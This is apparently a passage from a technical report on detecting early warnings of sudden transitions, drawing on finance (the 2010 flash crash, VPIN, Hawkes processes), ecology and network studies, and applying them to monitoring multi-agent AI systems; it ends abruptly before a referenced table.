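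Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, in *Frequency of Observation and the Estimation of Integrated Volatility*, looked for the sampling interval at which this starts to matter in dollar–euro trading in 2005. They used the midpoint between the best buying and selling offers, which removes the simplest form of bounce, but intervals shorter than 15 to 20 seconds still inflated the estimates. On 3 October, for example, estimated volatility (the square root of variance) rose from about 9% at long intervals towards 11% at the shortest, so the errors had raised the variance estimate by about half. By the formula, they would add only about 3% at 15 seconds, too little to notice. Noise of this kind may explain why 30 seconds worked better than 15 for two of the three currency records that Wen and colleagues studied.

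At one-second intervals, 86% of the price changes were zero, which is one reason to measure by number of trades instead of elapsed time. The shortest safe interval also varied with the market and the day. For ten-year US Treasury notes, it was two to three minutes on ordinary days but about 40 seconds on days with major economic news, when trading was heavier.

An observer can correct for noise instead of discarding the fast data. Chaboud and colleagues used the correlation between successive price changes to cancel much of the noise, which shortened the safe sampling interval for dollar–euro trading to between two and five seconds. Aït-Sahalia, Mykland and Zhang (2005), in *How Often to Sample a Continuous-Time Process*, conclude that modelling the noise and using all the data is better than sampling less often.

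### Correlations that shrink at short intervals

Rising correlation between stocks is another possible warning sign. Guttal and colleagues found that correlation rose between most pairs of companies in the Dow before the 2008 crash. But the measured correlation between two stocks shrinks as the sampling interval gets shorter, a pattern called the Epps effect. One cause is that the stocks do not trade at the same moments. If news affects both companies, one stock may trade at its new price immediately and the other a minute later. At ten-second intervals, the two price changes fall into different intervals and look unrelated.

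Tóth and Kertész (2007), in *The Epps effect revisited*, illustrate this with two simulated stocks that follow exactly the same underlying price but trade at independent random times. If w is the average wait between trades and d is the sampling interval, the measured correlation in this model is

1 − (1 − exp(−d/w))/(d/w)

The true correlation is one. With an average wait of 60 seconds, the measured value is 0.08 at ten-second intervals, 0.37 at one minute and 0.90 at ten minutes.

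The timing of trades explains only part of the Epps effect. Trading on the New York Stock Exchange became five to ten times more frequent between 1993 and 2003, which should have made the effect fade at much shorter intervals. For Coca-Cola and Pepsi, however, the interval at which the correlation reached 63% of its long-run value fell only from 920 to 800 seconds, and two other pairs showed no clear trend either. Tóth and Kertész conclude that the remaining delay reflects the time people need to react to news.

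### The same errors in agent logs

In agent logs, the closest equivalent to bid-ask bounce may be the way an agent alternates between waiting for its language model and calling a tool. The number of agents calling tools fluctuates from moment to moment even when the workload is steady. Noise can also come from automatic retries, which log the same request several times, and from logging software that writes entries in batches.

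An operator could look for a safe sampling interval as Chaboud and colleagues did, by adding up a day's squared changes at many intervals and plotting the totals. As the interval gets very short, noise makes the total rise steeply. For an observable that returns to a usual level, the simple model predicts that the total also falls once the interval exceeds the recovery time. The useful intervals lie on the flat part of the curve between these two regions. If the curve has no flat part, the noise is too strong to use this observable without a correction.

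The Epps effect could hide herding among agents. Suppose two companies' agents follow the same signal, but each acts at independent random times, on average every 20 seconds. By the formula above, the measured correlation between them would be 0.02 at one-second intervals and 0.90 at 200-second intervals. Differences between the companies' clocks would lower the measured correlation further at short intervals.

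*Compensating asynchrony effects in the calculation of financial correlations* (2009) corrects the part of the effect that comes from trades happening at different moments, using only the price and time of each trade. A similar correction for agents would need the exact time of every action, not just totals per minute. It would not remove the delay caused by the agents' own reaction times, which heavier traffic might not shorten. Measuring herding among slow agents may therefore require intervals of minutes, even if the market they trade in recovers within a second and its autocorrelation has to be measured several times a second. Operators can compute both measures from one record if they store each action with its exact time and choose the intervals afterwards.

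## Beehives and species networks: choosing which variable to measure

A record with the right timing still gives no warning if it contains the wrong variable. Besides their simulations, Proverbio and colleagues analysed temperature records from ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. In 2018, researchers left five colonies exposed to *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and protected the other five, which stood four kilometres away. Four of the exposed colonies died, and all the protected ones survived.

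A probe in the centre of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. Bees hold the hive near 35 °C in summer, so an unsteady temperature might mean the colony is weakening. Proverbio and colleagues computed several indicators from the full readings and from daily averages, then tested how well trends in these indicators separated dying colonies from survivors. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen dying colony shows a stronger trend than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

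Variance scored 0.32 on the daily averages and 0.53 on the full readings. Autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. The fall in average temperature, a much simpler measure, scored highest, at 0.57 and 0.66. Even those scores could be luck, because with only ten colonies chance typically shifts a score by about 0.19.

Proverbio and colleagues also chose the alarm threshold that best separated the two groups, and dated the first lasting alarm from falling average temperature. With the full readings, the method raised an alarm for all ten hives. With daily averages, it raised one for all five protected hives but only three of the exposed hives, so a beekeeper could not have used these alarms to decide which colonies to treat. Nobody recorded the exact dates of death, so the lead time is unknown. Proverbio and colleagues still think an inaccurate alert a month ahead could be worth having if it leads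 to preventive action.

### Variable, sensor or theory

The sensor was probably not the main problem. It could detect changes of about 0.06 °C, and 72 readings a day are plenty for a colony that declines over months.

The choice of temperature as the variable was a more serious problem. In four hives, the temperature stayed steady between August and October while the number of bees fell. In three, the temperature fell later in the autumn while the number of bees held steady or rose. Bees regulate the temperature, so a shrinking colony can keep it normal for some time. The temperature also changed with the season, shifting abruptly in most hives around mid-October whether or not the colony was dying.

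Measuring a better variable would not have been enough by itself. Three models of colony growth predict slower recovery before a collapse, so the theory applies. But when Proverbio and colleagues simulated the number of bees directly, the indicators still needed about 1,600 days of data to become significant, and mites can kill a colony within one or two years. In these models the population also shrinks steadily towards zero as more foragers die, instead of dropping suddenly from a high level. A direct count of bees would therefore show the decline without a test for slowing down.

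Cloud services often add servers automatically when load rises, which keeps response times steady, much as bees keep a hive warm. An observer who recorded only response times might see nothing wrong until the service ran out of servers. The number of servers needed to keep response times normal would probably be a better measure.

### The slowest direction of recovery

In a system with many parts, recovery does not slow down equally everywhere. Suppose two companies' agents hand tasks to each other. Let x and y be the lengths of their task queues, measured from the usual level, and let b be the strength with which a backlog at one company creates work at the other:

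rate of change of x = −3x + by + random noise

rate of change of y = −3y + bx + random noise

Adding the equations shows that the total backlog, x + y, recovers at the rate 3 − b. Subtracting them shows that the difference, x − y, recovers at the rate 3 + b. If b grows from 1 to 2.5 per second, the total recovers four times more slowly, while the difference recovers faster. At b = 3 the total no longer recovers. The system's slowest direction, the combination of changes that takes longest to fade, is both queues growing together.

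The table assumes equal, independent noise in both queues and ten measurements a second.

| Observable | Autocorrelation before and after | Change in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Total backlog | 0.82 and 0.95 | Four times as large |
| One company's queue | 0.77 and 0.92 | 2.9 times as large |
| Difference between the queues | 0.67 and 0.58 | Falls by 27% |

An engineer responsible for balancing the load would naturally watch the difference, and would conclude that the system was becoming more stable.

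Whether slowing down is detectable also depends on the kind of disturbance. If every disturbance only moves a task from one company to the other, the total never changes, and each queue behaves like the difference between the two. No observable would then show slowing down, even though a burst of new work for both companies would take four times as long to clear as before.

### Collapses without warning

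Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found the same problem in a published ecological model of a predator and its prey. The model divides the prey into juveniles and adults, and the predator eats only the adults. Boerlijst and colleagues slowly raised the predator's death rate until its population collapsed. They computed each indicator value from 50,000 time units of simulation, so a lack of data can't explain the results.

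Predator numbers gave no warning, whichever population the disturbances struck. Juvenile numbers gave a warning when random disturbances struck the juveniles or struck all three groups independently. When disturbances struck only the adults, or struck all three groups identically, no group gave a warning and every autocorrelation fell. This happened because the slowest direction consists almost entirely of changes in juvenile numbers, and disturbances to the adults mostly set off oscillations that died out faster as the collapse approached.

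Boerlijst and colleagues point out that fish stock monitoring often covers only older fish. An observer of AI agents could make a similar mistake by watching only the part expected to fail, such as a market price or a shared service.

*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* qualifies this result for measurements that combine a slowing variable with an unrelated stable one. If disturbances reach the slowing variable and it contributes to the measurement, the warning eventually appears, but perhaps only very close to the transition. Suppose a tenth of the variance in a message count initially comes from a process whose recovery time grows from one second to four. The variance of that process quadruples, but the total variance rises by only 30%. If the observer samples every half second and the other traffic starts with the same autocorrelation, the autocorrelation of the count rises from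 0.61 to 0.69, while that of the slowing process alone rises to 0.88. By the earlier formula for window length, detecting the change in the count would take roughly 12 minutes of data, compared with 50 seconds for the process alone.

Anyone who mistakes the mixture for the slowing variable will also think that the transition is further away than it is.

Extra variables can also amplify a signal. In the simple model, each random disturbance is independent of the one before. If the disturbances come from a second process with a memory of two seconds, the formulas in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* imply that the same slowdown raises the variance eightfold rather than fourfold. But the measurements also resemble each other more, so a reliable estimate needs a longer window, and the stronger signal is not always easier to detect.

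### Finding the parts worth measuring

If the slowest direction is unknown, an observer can try to find it in the data. Lever, van de Leemput and colleagues (2019) did this for simulated networks of plants and pollinators in *Foreseeing the future of mutualistic communities beyond collapse*. Near a transition, a population spends more time away from its usual state in the direction from which it recovers slowly. They therefore used principal component analysis to look for the combination of pollinator species whose numbers varied most. The longer tail of the fluctuations indicated which way the system would tip, and so which species would lose and gain.

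The method correctly predicted almost all of the transitions when species did not compete, but about half under the strongest competition tested, because many networks tipped into oscillations or chaos whose outcome depended on chance. It also underestimated some total collapses, probably because the loss of a few species led to the loss of the others. Agents that bid against each other may likewise be harder to predict than agents that depend on each other's work.

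The method needs simultaneous records of every species, and it is less accurate when the records are short. To reduce the measurement needed, Lever and colleagues suggest monitoring a few species for slowing down and measuring all of them only once a warning appears. For fast agents, the full measurement would have to start automatically.

The right species to monitor also depends on which collapse matters. In *Landscape quantifies the intermediate state and transition dynamics in ecological networks*, many pollinators died out before the whole network collapsed. Specialist species, which disappeared first, probably gave false warnings of total collapse. Species that survived the first wave of losses gave earlier and more accurate warnings.

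Looking for the largest fluctuations has a further weakness, because some parts of a system are simply noisier than others. *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes* (Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren, 2024) therefore compares the variance at two levels of stress, one far from the transition and one closer to it. It divides the rise in variance by the combined uncertainty of the two estimates, so a higher score means a clearer signal. The table gives the paper's scores for a system of two parts, in which the first part tips before the second and influences it. Each variance is estimated from 100 measurements.

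| Situation | First part alone | Second part alone | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second part far from tipping | 2.58 | 1.27 | 2.78 |
| Both parts close to tipping | 2.58 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Second part far from tipping, with twice the noise | 2.58 | 0.97 | 2.12 |

Averaging helps when both parts carry some signal, because their random errors partly cancel. In the last row, the second part has the larger variance but the weaker signal, and including it makes the warning worse. A system that ranked agents by how erratically they behaved would have chosen the part with the weaker signal.

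Masuda and colleagues then used the same score to choose up to five parts from larger simulated networks. These sets usually gave clearer warnings than randomly chosen sets of the same size, especially when the parts differed in noise. In one network of 50 parts, using all 50 worked better still. The method can be used without knowing which parts influence which, but it requires measurements taken when the system was already fairly close to tipping, so an operator who had seen only calm conditions could not calculate the score.

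### Many agents at one moment

When a population changes quickly, there may never be a long record of any one member. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, instead use a single reading from each of many members. Because differences between members normally obscure the signal in such a snapshot, Bandara and colleagues subtract each member's average over a calm period from its reading, then compute the variance of the results across the population.

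In simulations of ten kinds of transition on 40 networks, this variance usually rose more and more steeply before the transition. It did so in at least 85% of the networks for eight of the ten kinds, and in 60% for the worst kind. It gave a clearer trend than 200 successive measurements of a single member. Measuring about 20% of the members worked almost as well as measuring all of them, and those members could be chosen at random.

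This could suit fast agents better than any method that needs a long window of data. But it requires a calm-period average for each agent, which a newly started agent does not have. False alarms are another concern, because every simulated system eventually tipped, so the method was not tested on one that stayed stable. If ordinary growth in traffic affects some agents more than others, they will move away from their usual levels by different amounts, and the variance will rise with no danger of collapse. Bandara and colleagues did not test the method on real data.

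### Synchronization seen from a few members

Agents may also become dangerous by acting in step, for example when they all sell at once. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, studied this kind of synchronization in simulated oscillators, each of which repeats a cycle at its own natural speed. The oscillators begin to move together as the links between them strengthen. Kato and Masuda tried to anticipate this by watching only three to five oscillators in networks of 43 to 217.

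They compared three indicators: the average agreement among the watched members, the variance of that agreement over time, and how much each member fluctuated around its own steady pace. They tested each for the accelerating rise that Masuda's curve-fitting method detects. The table shows the percentage of 900 runs in which the method raised an alarm before the transition.

| Members watched | Average agreement | Variance of agreement | Individual fluctuations |
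|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chosen by behaviour close to the transition | 90% | 1% | 100% |
| Chosen by behaviour at half the critical link strength | 56% | 2% | 88% |
| Those with the most links | 76% | 5% | 91% |
| Chosen at random | 38% | 2% | 82% |
| Those with the fewest links | 9% | 0% | 35% |

The variance of agreement worked perfectly when measured across the whole population, but almost never when measured across a few members. A few independent oscillators often drift into and out of step by chance, which probably hides the change. An indicator that works for a platform with access to every agent may therefore be useless to a company that can observe only its own agents.

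The choice of members affected individual fluctuations much less. Even so, choosing members by their behaviour required one earlier measurement of the whole network. Kato and Masuda also could not estimate the rate of false alarms, because in every simulation they increased the link strength until the network synchronized.

### Candidate observables for agents

None of these studies measured AI agents, so their implications for agents are inferences that still need testing.

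**Message rate.** The total number of messages per second is easy to count, but it mixes many unrelated activities. The slowing process may therefore contribute little of its variance, as with the observable that got only a tenth of its variance from that process. Counting each type of message or each pair of companies separately would dilute the signal less. A message rate also measures a flow rather than an accumulated quantity such as a backlog. In the model with a position and a velocity, only the position showed slowing down, which is a reason not to rely on flows alone.

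An agent that gets no answer often repeats its request, which adds load to a service that is already having trouble responding. If each failed request causes r further failures on average, bursts of failures die out when r is below one, but they last longer the closer r is to one. Estimating r directly would be like measuring the death rate of bees instead of the hive temperature. It requires records that link each retry to the failure that caused it, not just a count of errors. The share of requests that are retries is easier to measure, and the hive result suggests tracking its average as well as its variance.

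**Queue length.** Queues hold the effects of past disturbances, so if the danger is overload, slow recovery should be visible in them. The two-company example suggests adding up the queues that feed each other, because the difference between them can look healthier as the danger grows. If the operator automatically adds capacity, this may keep the queue short, much as bees keep a hive warm, so the record should include the added capacity too.

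**Agreement between agents** is the closest match to the synchronization study, but language-model agents do not go through regular cycles. An observer would first have to define agreement, such as the share of agents that choose the same supplier or buy in the same minute. An observer with access to only a few agents would probably learn more from how each one departs from its own usual behaviour than from the variance of their agreement. The nearest test with language models is the naming game described earlier, which does not establish whether any of these indicators changes before a switch.

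**Spending.** Spending is an indirect measure because it also changes when a provider alters its prices or an operator switches models. A running total has no usual level to return to, so an observer would need spending per minute or per task. Agents' spending varies widely, so it makes sense to divide each agent's spending by its own calm-period average, unless that average is close to zero. The nearest test with language-model agents is the simulation in *Human Values Matter*, which did not use bills or payment records.

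Operators could compare these observables by experiment. In *Data-driven identification of reliable sensor species to predict regime shifts*, Ghadami, Chen and Epureanu (2020) adapted an engineering method to find the slowest direction of an ecosystem from its natural fluctuations and its responses to small disturbances. The method then ranks the parts of the ecosystem by how reliably they would signal a coming transition. In a test environment, an operator could add a small burst of tasks, record all five observables and see which take longest to return to normal. The operator would have to repeat the experiment as conditions changed, because the slowest direction in Lever and colleagues' simulations shifted before the networks tipped.

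## The flash crash of 2010: time counted in trades, and the audit trail built afterwards

An observer has to choose how to count time as well as what to measure. A busy market can trade as much in one minute as it normally does in half an hour, so an indicator updated every minute covers much more trading at some times than at others, while one updated every 40,000 contracts always covers the same amount. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. The crash drew attention to an indicator that counts time in trades, and it led regulators to demand a record of nearly every order in the US stock market.

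The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades electronically in Chicago. Investors were already nervous about economic news from Europe, and by mid-afternoon buyers had become scarce (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investor started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, together worth more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

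The table follows the joint staff report of the two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling. It sells about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. Arbitrageurs buy futures and sell shares, which spreads the fall to the stock market |
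| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions very briefly, trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 |

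CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, told Congress that the E-mini reopened at about 1,056 points and gained more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

A count of trades can mislead. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the most intense seconds, high-frequency traders accounted for 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were passing the same contracts back and forth. The selling program, which set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, counted these trades as ordinary volume, so it could sell roughly 2,400 more contracts in the following minute. Agents that keep forwarding a task to each other could likewise produce a high message count while getting little done.

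### What the regulators lacked

The crash lasted less than 14 minutes, from the start of the selling program to the trading pause. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared 12 days later. The full report took 147 days and was published on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

Records of the futures market were fairly good, because one exchange handled all E-mini trading. CME Group's staff reviewed more than three million system messages from the hour around the crash. Shares traded on many exchanges and private venues, and no single record covered them. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that investigators could ask brokers for records called "blue sheets", which list only completed trades. Blue sheets omit orders that a trader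 changed or cancelled, so they cannot show buyers withdrawing from a market.

A separate audit trail recorded orders, but it did not extend to all exchange-listed shares until 2011, and options had their own audit trail. Combining these sources meant converting formats and matching records that often shared no identifier. The SEC calls the process slow and error-prone. Anyone investigating an agent ecosystem would face a similar problem if each operator numbered its tasks in its own way.

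### Why count time in trades

Suppose each trade moves the price by a small random amount. The more trades an interval contains, the more the price can move, so a mixture of quiet and busy minutes produces many tiny changes and a few enormous ones. Statisticians measure the share of extreme values with kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution. If the number of trades per interval varies, the kurtosis of the price changes is approximately

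3(1 + c²)

where c is the standard deviation of the number of trades divided by its mean. If nine minutes in ten have 100 trades and the tenth has 1,000, c² is about 2 and the kurtosis is about 9. An observer who instead records the price every 190 trades, the average number per minute, gets a kurtosis of 3 from the same market. Variance estimated from such data settles down much sooner, because no single busy minute dominates it.

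Real markets show part of this improvement. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, sampled E-mini prices an average of 50 times a day from 2008 to 2011, first at equal time intervals and then at equal volumes. The kurtosis of price changes fell from 34.2 to 20.5. Past price changes explained 4.5% of the variation in the size of the next one, down from 9.8%. A kurtosis of 20.5 is still far from that of a normal distribution, so uneven trading accounts for only some of the extreme moves.

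Event time can also create a false warning, because a market may recover at a pace set by trades or by the clock. Using the simple model from the first section, the table shows the autocorrelations before and after trading speeds up from 100 to 1,000 trades a second while the market stays equally stable.

| Time the market needs to recover | Sampled every 5 seconds | Sampled every 500 trades |
|---|---|---|
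| 1,000 trades | 0.61 and 0.01 | 0.61 and 0.61 |
| 10 seconds | 0.61 and 0.61 | 0.61 and 0.95 |

In the bottom right cell, the market appears to be losing stability, although it still recovers in ten seconds. This error may also arise with language-model agents, because a model takes the same number of seconds to read and reply however many messages other agents exchange in the meantime.

Event time also hides sudden changes of pace, which can be informative. A thousand messages look the same in event time whether they took an hour or a second. If the agents stop sending messages because a shared service has failed, the indicator stops updating. An operator with exact timestamps can avoid both problems by computing indicators in both event time and clock time, and by separately tracking how long each thousand events takes.

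### How VPIN works

The best-known indicator in event time is VPIN (Volume-Synchronized Probability of Informed Trading). It is meant to measure the risk that market makers, the firms that offer to buy and sell at all times, are trading with people who know something they don't. When that happens, market makers keep buying just before the price falls or selling just before it rises. Easley and colleagues call such trading "toxic". Market makers who notice it may withdraw, and the market then loses the orders that normally absorb a large sale.

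The calculation divides trading into buckets of equal volume, each with V contracts. V is one-fiftieth of an average day's volume, or about 40,000 contracts for the E-mini. Trade records do not state who started a trade, so the method infers it from the price. In the 2012 version, the share of one minute's volume that counts as buying is

Z(price change / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of one-minute price changes and Z is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives 0.5 for no change and 0.84 for a rise of one standard deviation. The rest counts as selling. VPIN is the average imbalance over the last 50 buckets:

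VPIN = sum of |buys − sells| / (50 × V)

Suppose a bucket of 40,000 contracts fills in two minutes, with 20,000 traded in each minute. The price rises by one standard deviation in the first minute and stays the same in the second. The method counts about 16,800 contracts as bought in the first minute and 10,000 in the second, so 26,800 count as bought and 13,200 as sold. The bucket's imbalance is 13,600 contracts, or 0.34 of its volume.

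An earlier version assigned each minute entirely to buying or selling. It counted a minute as buying if the price rose, and kept the previous minute's label if the price did not change. It would count both minutes in this example as buying, for an imbalance of 1, so the two versions can differ widely on the same trades.

VPIN changes each time a bucket fills, about 50 times on an average day. On 6 May it changed 137 times, and some values covered only a few hours of trading instead of the usual 24. The window shortened automatically as trading sped up.

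### Did VPIN give a warning?

Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, reported that VPIN had risen in the hours and days before the crash. In the published version, it entered the highest 10% of its past values by 11:55 a.m. and the highest 5% by 1:08 p.m. By 2:30, two minutes before the selling program started, it had reached its highest level in the E-mini's history. They proposed that regulators use VPIN to decide when to slow or halt trading, and that an exchange offer a futures contract on it. They had applied for a patent on VPIN and had a financial interest in its success.

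Their later data show a clear link between VPIN and large price moves. The price moved more than 0.75% by the next bucket after about 15% of the VPIN values in the top 5%, and never after those in the bottom 5%. But about 85% of the highest values were not followed by such a move.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) rebuilt the indicator from the complete record of E-mini trades since January 2008. They found that VPIN was high before the crash but reached its record only afterwards. The original version had exceeded its 2:30 p.m. level that day on 26 earlier days, and the 2012 version had done so on 49. Readings this high occurred about once or twice a month.

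The percentages in the original claim make the signal look rarer than it was. With 50 readings a day, the highest 1% of readings can be concentrated in a few days or spread across many. *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) reports that the 2012 version of VPIN reached its highest 1% on about 3% of days, or eight days a year. It reached its highest 10%, a level its inventors had suggested for trading halts, on 16% of days, or about 40 a year. An alarm for agents that updates many times a minute should report how many days contain an alarm instead of the share of readings above a threshold.

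Andersen and Bondarenko's more basic objection is that faster trading raises VPIN even when buying and selling stay balanced. In their example, six blocks of trades arrive one per minute and the measured imbalance is zero. When the same trades arrive faster, more of them share a minute and receive the same label. As the speed rises from two to six times the original, the measured imbalance becomes 0.4, 0, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

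To isolate this effect, they replaced the labels with coin tosses. If a bucket contains Q minutes of equal volume, the expected imbalance is 1 for one minute, 0.5 for two and about 0.25 for ten. For large Q it is approximately

√(2/(πQ))

Between 2:40 and 2:55 p.m., each bucket filled in less than a minute, so the original version had to approach its maximum no matter who was buying or selling.

The 2012 version reduces this problem by splitting each minute's volume, and Easley and colleagues give a short proof that faster trading leaves the expected imbalance unchanged. The proof assumes that the imbalance is spread evenly through the bucket, which leaves out the coin-toss effect, in which imbalances from different minutes cancel. In their own test, the average imbalance rose gradually as buckets contained fewer time intervals.

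Another weakness of the newer version is that it infers buying and selling from the size of the price change, so a volatile market produces a high VPIN. Volatility tends to persist, so VPIN predicts future volatility partly because it already reflects current volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko compared how well several measures predicted average price movement over the next 50 buckets.

| Predictor | Variation explained |
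|---|---|
| VPIN, original version | 8% |
| Trading speed alone, with coin-toss labels | 27% |
| Volume over the past day | 34% |
| VPIN, 2012 version | 39% |
| VIX, an index of expected volatility based on option prices | 78% |

This test covers ordinary volatility, so an indicator could fail it and still detect rare crashes. One flash crash is not enough data to settle that question. But the VIX, divided by its average over the previous month, was also closer to its extreme at 2 p.m. than the 2012 version of VPIN was. Andersen and Bondarenko use this comparison to show that simpler public data looked at least as alarming, not to present the VIX measure as a crash indicator.

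### The reply

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supported VPIN. They considered earlier isolated peaks irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed in its highest 1% for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko could not reproduce that result. In their data, neither version of VPIN was in its highest 1% even at 2:30. They also found 39 earlier days for the original version, and 131 for the newer one, on which VPIN had stayed for an hour at the level it held in the last hour before the crash.

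Andersen and Bondarenko replied that the independent studies confirmed the link between VPIN and later volatility but did not compare VPIN with simpler predictors. They added that one of VPIN's inventors was affiliated with the laboratory that produced the main studies.

The two sides also disagree about the starting point, which determines where one bucket ends and the next begins. Easley and colleagues tried 1,000 starting points and found a typical difference of 0.015, small compared with an average VPIN of 0.23. Andersen and Bondarenko tried 400 for the day of the crash and found that VPIN ranged from 0.52 to 0.56 at 2:30 p.m. and from 0.66 to 0.74 at 3 p.m. These results are compatible, because the starting point matters little for the long-run average but could decide whether an alarm with a fixed threshold goes off on a critical day.

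Keeping the direction of the imbalance reduces this problem. VPIN counts 1,000 surplus purchases and 1,000 surplus sales the same way, so random imbalances add up instead of cancelling out. When Andersen and Bondarenko averaged signed imbalances instead, two very different VPIN curves became almost identical, and both showed selling pressure growing from about 1 p.m. The pressure increased markedly just after 2 p.m., half an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko warn that the signed measure may only restate the fall in price.

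This dispute suggests that VPIN was high on 6 May, but that it was high too often on other days to justify a halt. The coin-toss test may be more useful for agents than VPIN. An operator could adapt it by keeping the times of all messages, shuffling their contents and recomputing a proposed indicator. If the indicator still rises before an incident, it is measuring the speed of traffic, which is easier to measure directly.

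### When each event triggers others

The pace of events can be an indicator in its own right. In a Hawkes process, a model named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, some events arrive from outside at a base rate μ, and every event temporarily raises the chance of another. A common form is

rate at time t = μ + sum over past events of nβ exp(−β × time since the event)

Each event triggers n further events on average, after a typical delay of 1/β. Those trigger n² more, then n³, so one outside event leads to a cluster with an average size of

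1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

The earlier example, in which failed requests cause retries, is a process of this kind. The average cluster has five events at n = 0.8 and 20 at n = 0.95, although n has risen by less than a fifth. The average grows without limit as n approaches 1.

This model also shows critical slowing down. After a burst, the expected rate returns to normal at a speed of β(1 − n). If the typical delay is one second, the recovery time is five seconds at n = 0.8 and 20 seconds at n = 0.95. An operator who can estimate n therefore learns how close the system is to runaway growth, whereas autocorrelation shows only that recovery has slowed.

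The standard way to estimate n uses the exact time of every event. For each candidate set of μ, n and β, the analyst adds up the logarithms of the predicted rate at each event, then subtracts the number of events predicted for the whole period. The best values give the highest result. With these values, the predicted rate is high just before events and low during gaps.

A rougher method needs only counts. In windows much longer than the recovery time, the variance of the count divided by its mean approaches 1/(1 − n)², so

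n = 1 − √(mean/variance)

If windows contain 1,000 messages on average with a variance of 25,000, n is 0.8. Fifty windows are enough to estimate the variance to within about 20%, which puts n between roughly 0.78 and 0.82. If the recovery time is 20 seconds and each window is ten times as long, collecting 50 windows takes nearly three hours.

A changing base rate can make the estimate of n much too high. Suppose messages arrive independently and trigger nothing, so the true n is zero. Half the windows average 800 messages and half average 1,200, perhaps because some fall in office hours. The overall variance is then 41,000, and the formula gives n = 0.84, which would wrongly imply that earlier messages triggered most of the traffic. The method based on exact times can produce the same error if it assumes a constant μ, so the analyst has to model the daily cycle or use periods too short for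 the base rate to change much.

Coarse timestamps can make n too low or too high. If agents react within 10 milliseconds but the log records whole seconds, an entire cluster can receive one timestamp. Deleting the apparent duplicates then removes the triggered events and makes n too low. If logging software collects five unrelated messages and writes them with the same time, the fit may treat them as a cluster of five, which corresponds to an n of 0.8. Neither problem has much effect on counts in long windows, as long as the log keeps every event, so comparing the two methods is a simple way to check the timestamps.

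Researchers can disagree about n even when the timestamps are good. In 2012, Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette estimated that n for the E-mini had grown from about 0.3 in 1998 to at least 0.7 since 2007, as automated trading spread. In 2013, Stephen Hardiman, Nicolas Bercot and Jean-Philippe Bouchaud analysed the same contract but allowed the influence of each event to fade much more slowly. They found n close to one throughout the period. If they are right, the market is always near the threshold, and a high n cannot be used to tell a dangerous day from an ordinary one.

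### Price spikes shorter than a second

Most extreme price moves caused by machines are far shorter than the flash crash. For their 2013 paper *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a move if the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8% in total. They found 18,520 such crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day.

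The number of spikes rose steeply as their durations fell below the time people need to react. Johnson and colleagues compare these durations with the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster takes to notice that the king is in check. They interpret the change as a transition to a market in which only machines compete. The durations show that people could not have intervened, but they do not establish why the spikes occurred.

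Measurements taken once a second would miss many of these events. Even with faster sampling, a spike made of ten price changes ends before an indicator has the 30 to 50 observations it needs. Any warning would therefore have to come from conditions before the spike, such as a shortage of buy orders.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In 2012 the SEC ordered the stock exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record for the whole market. The SEC approved their plan in 2016, and they declared the system complete in July 2024, 14 years after the flash crash.

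Brokers and exchanges must report each time an order is created, passed on, received, changed, cancelled or traded. Each firm uses its own order numbers, so the central system links the reports into a chain and gives every event in the chain a common identifier. The investigators of 2010 had to do this linking by hand. When an order passes between firms, both sender and recipient report it, so one report can reveal an error in the other.

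The recorded sequence of events depends on the firms' clocks. Under the plan, brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time and exchanges within 100 microseconds, and both record electronic events to the millisecond or finer. Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds. In the busiest seconds of the flash crash, high-frequency traders exchanged about 180 contracts every 100 milliseconds. When orders are this close together, investigators can use the chain of linked orders to establish that one led to another, but they cannot tell from two brokers' timestamps which of two unrelated orders came first.

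The deadlines allow days for this work. The last column applies them to the flash crash, which happened on a Thursday, assuming they are counted in trading days.

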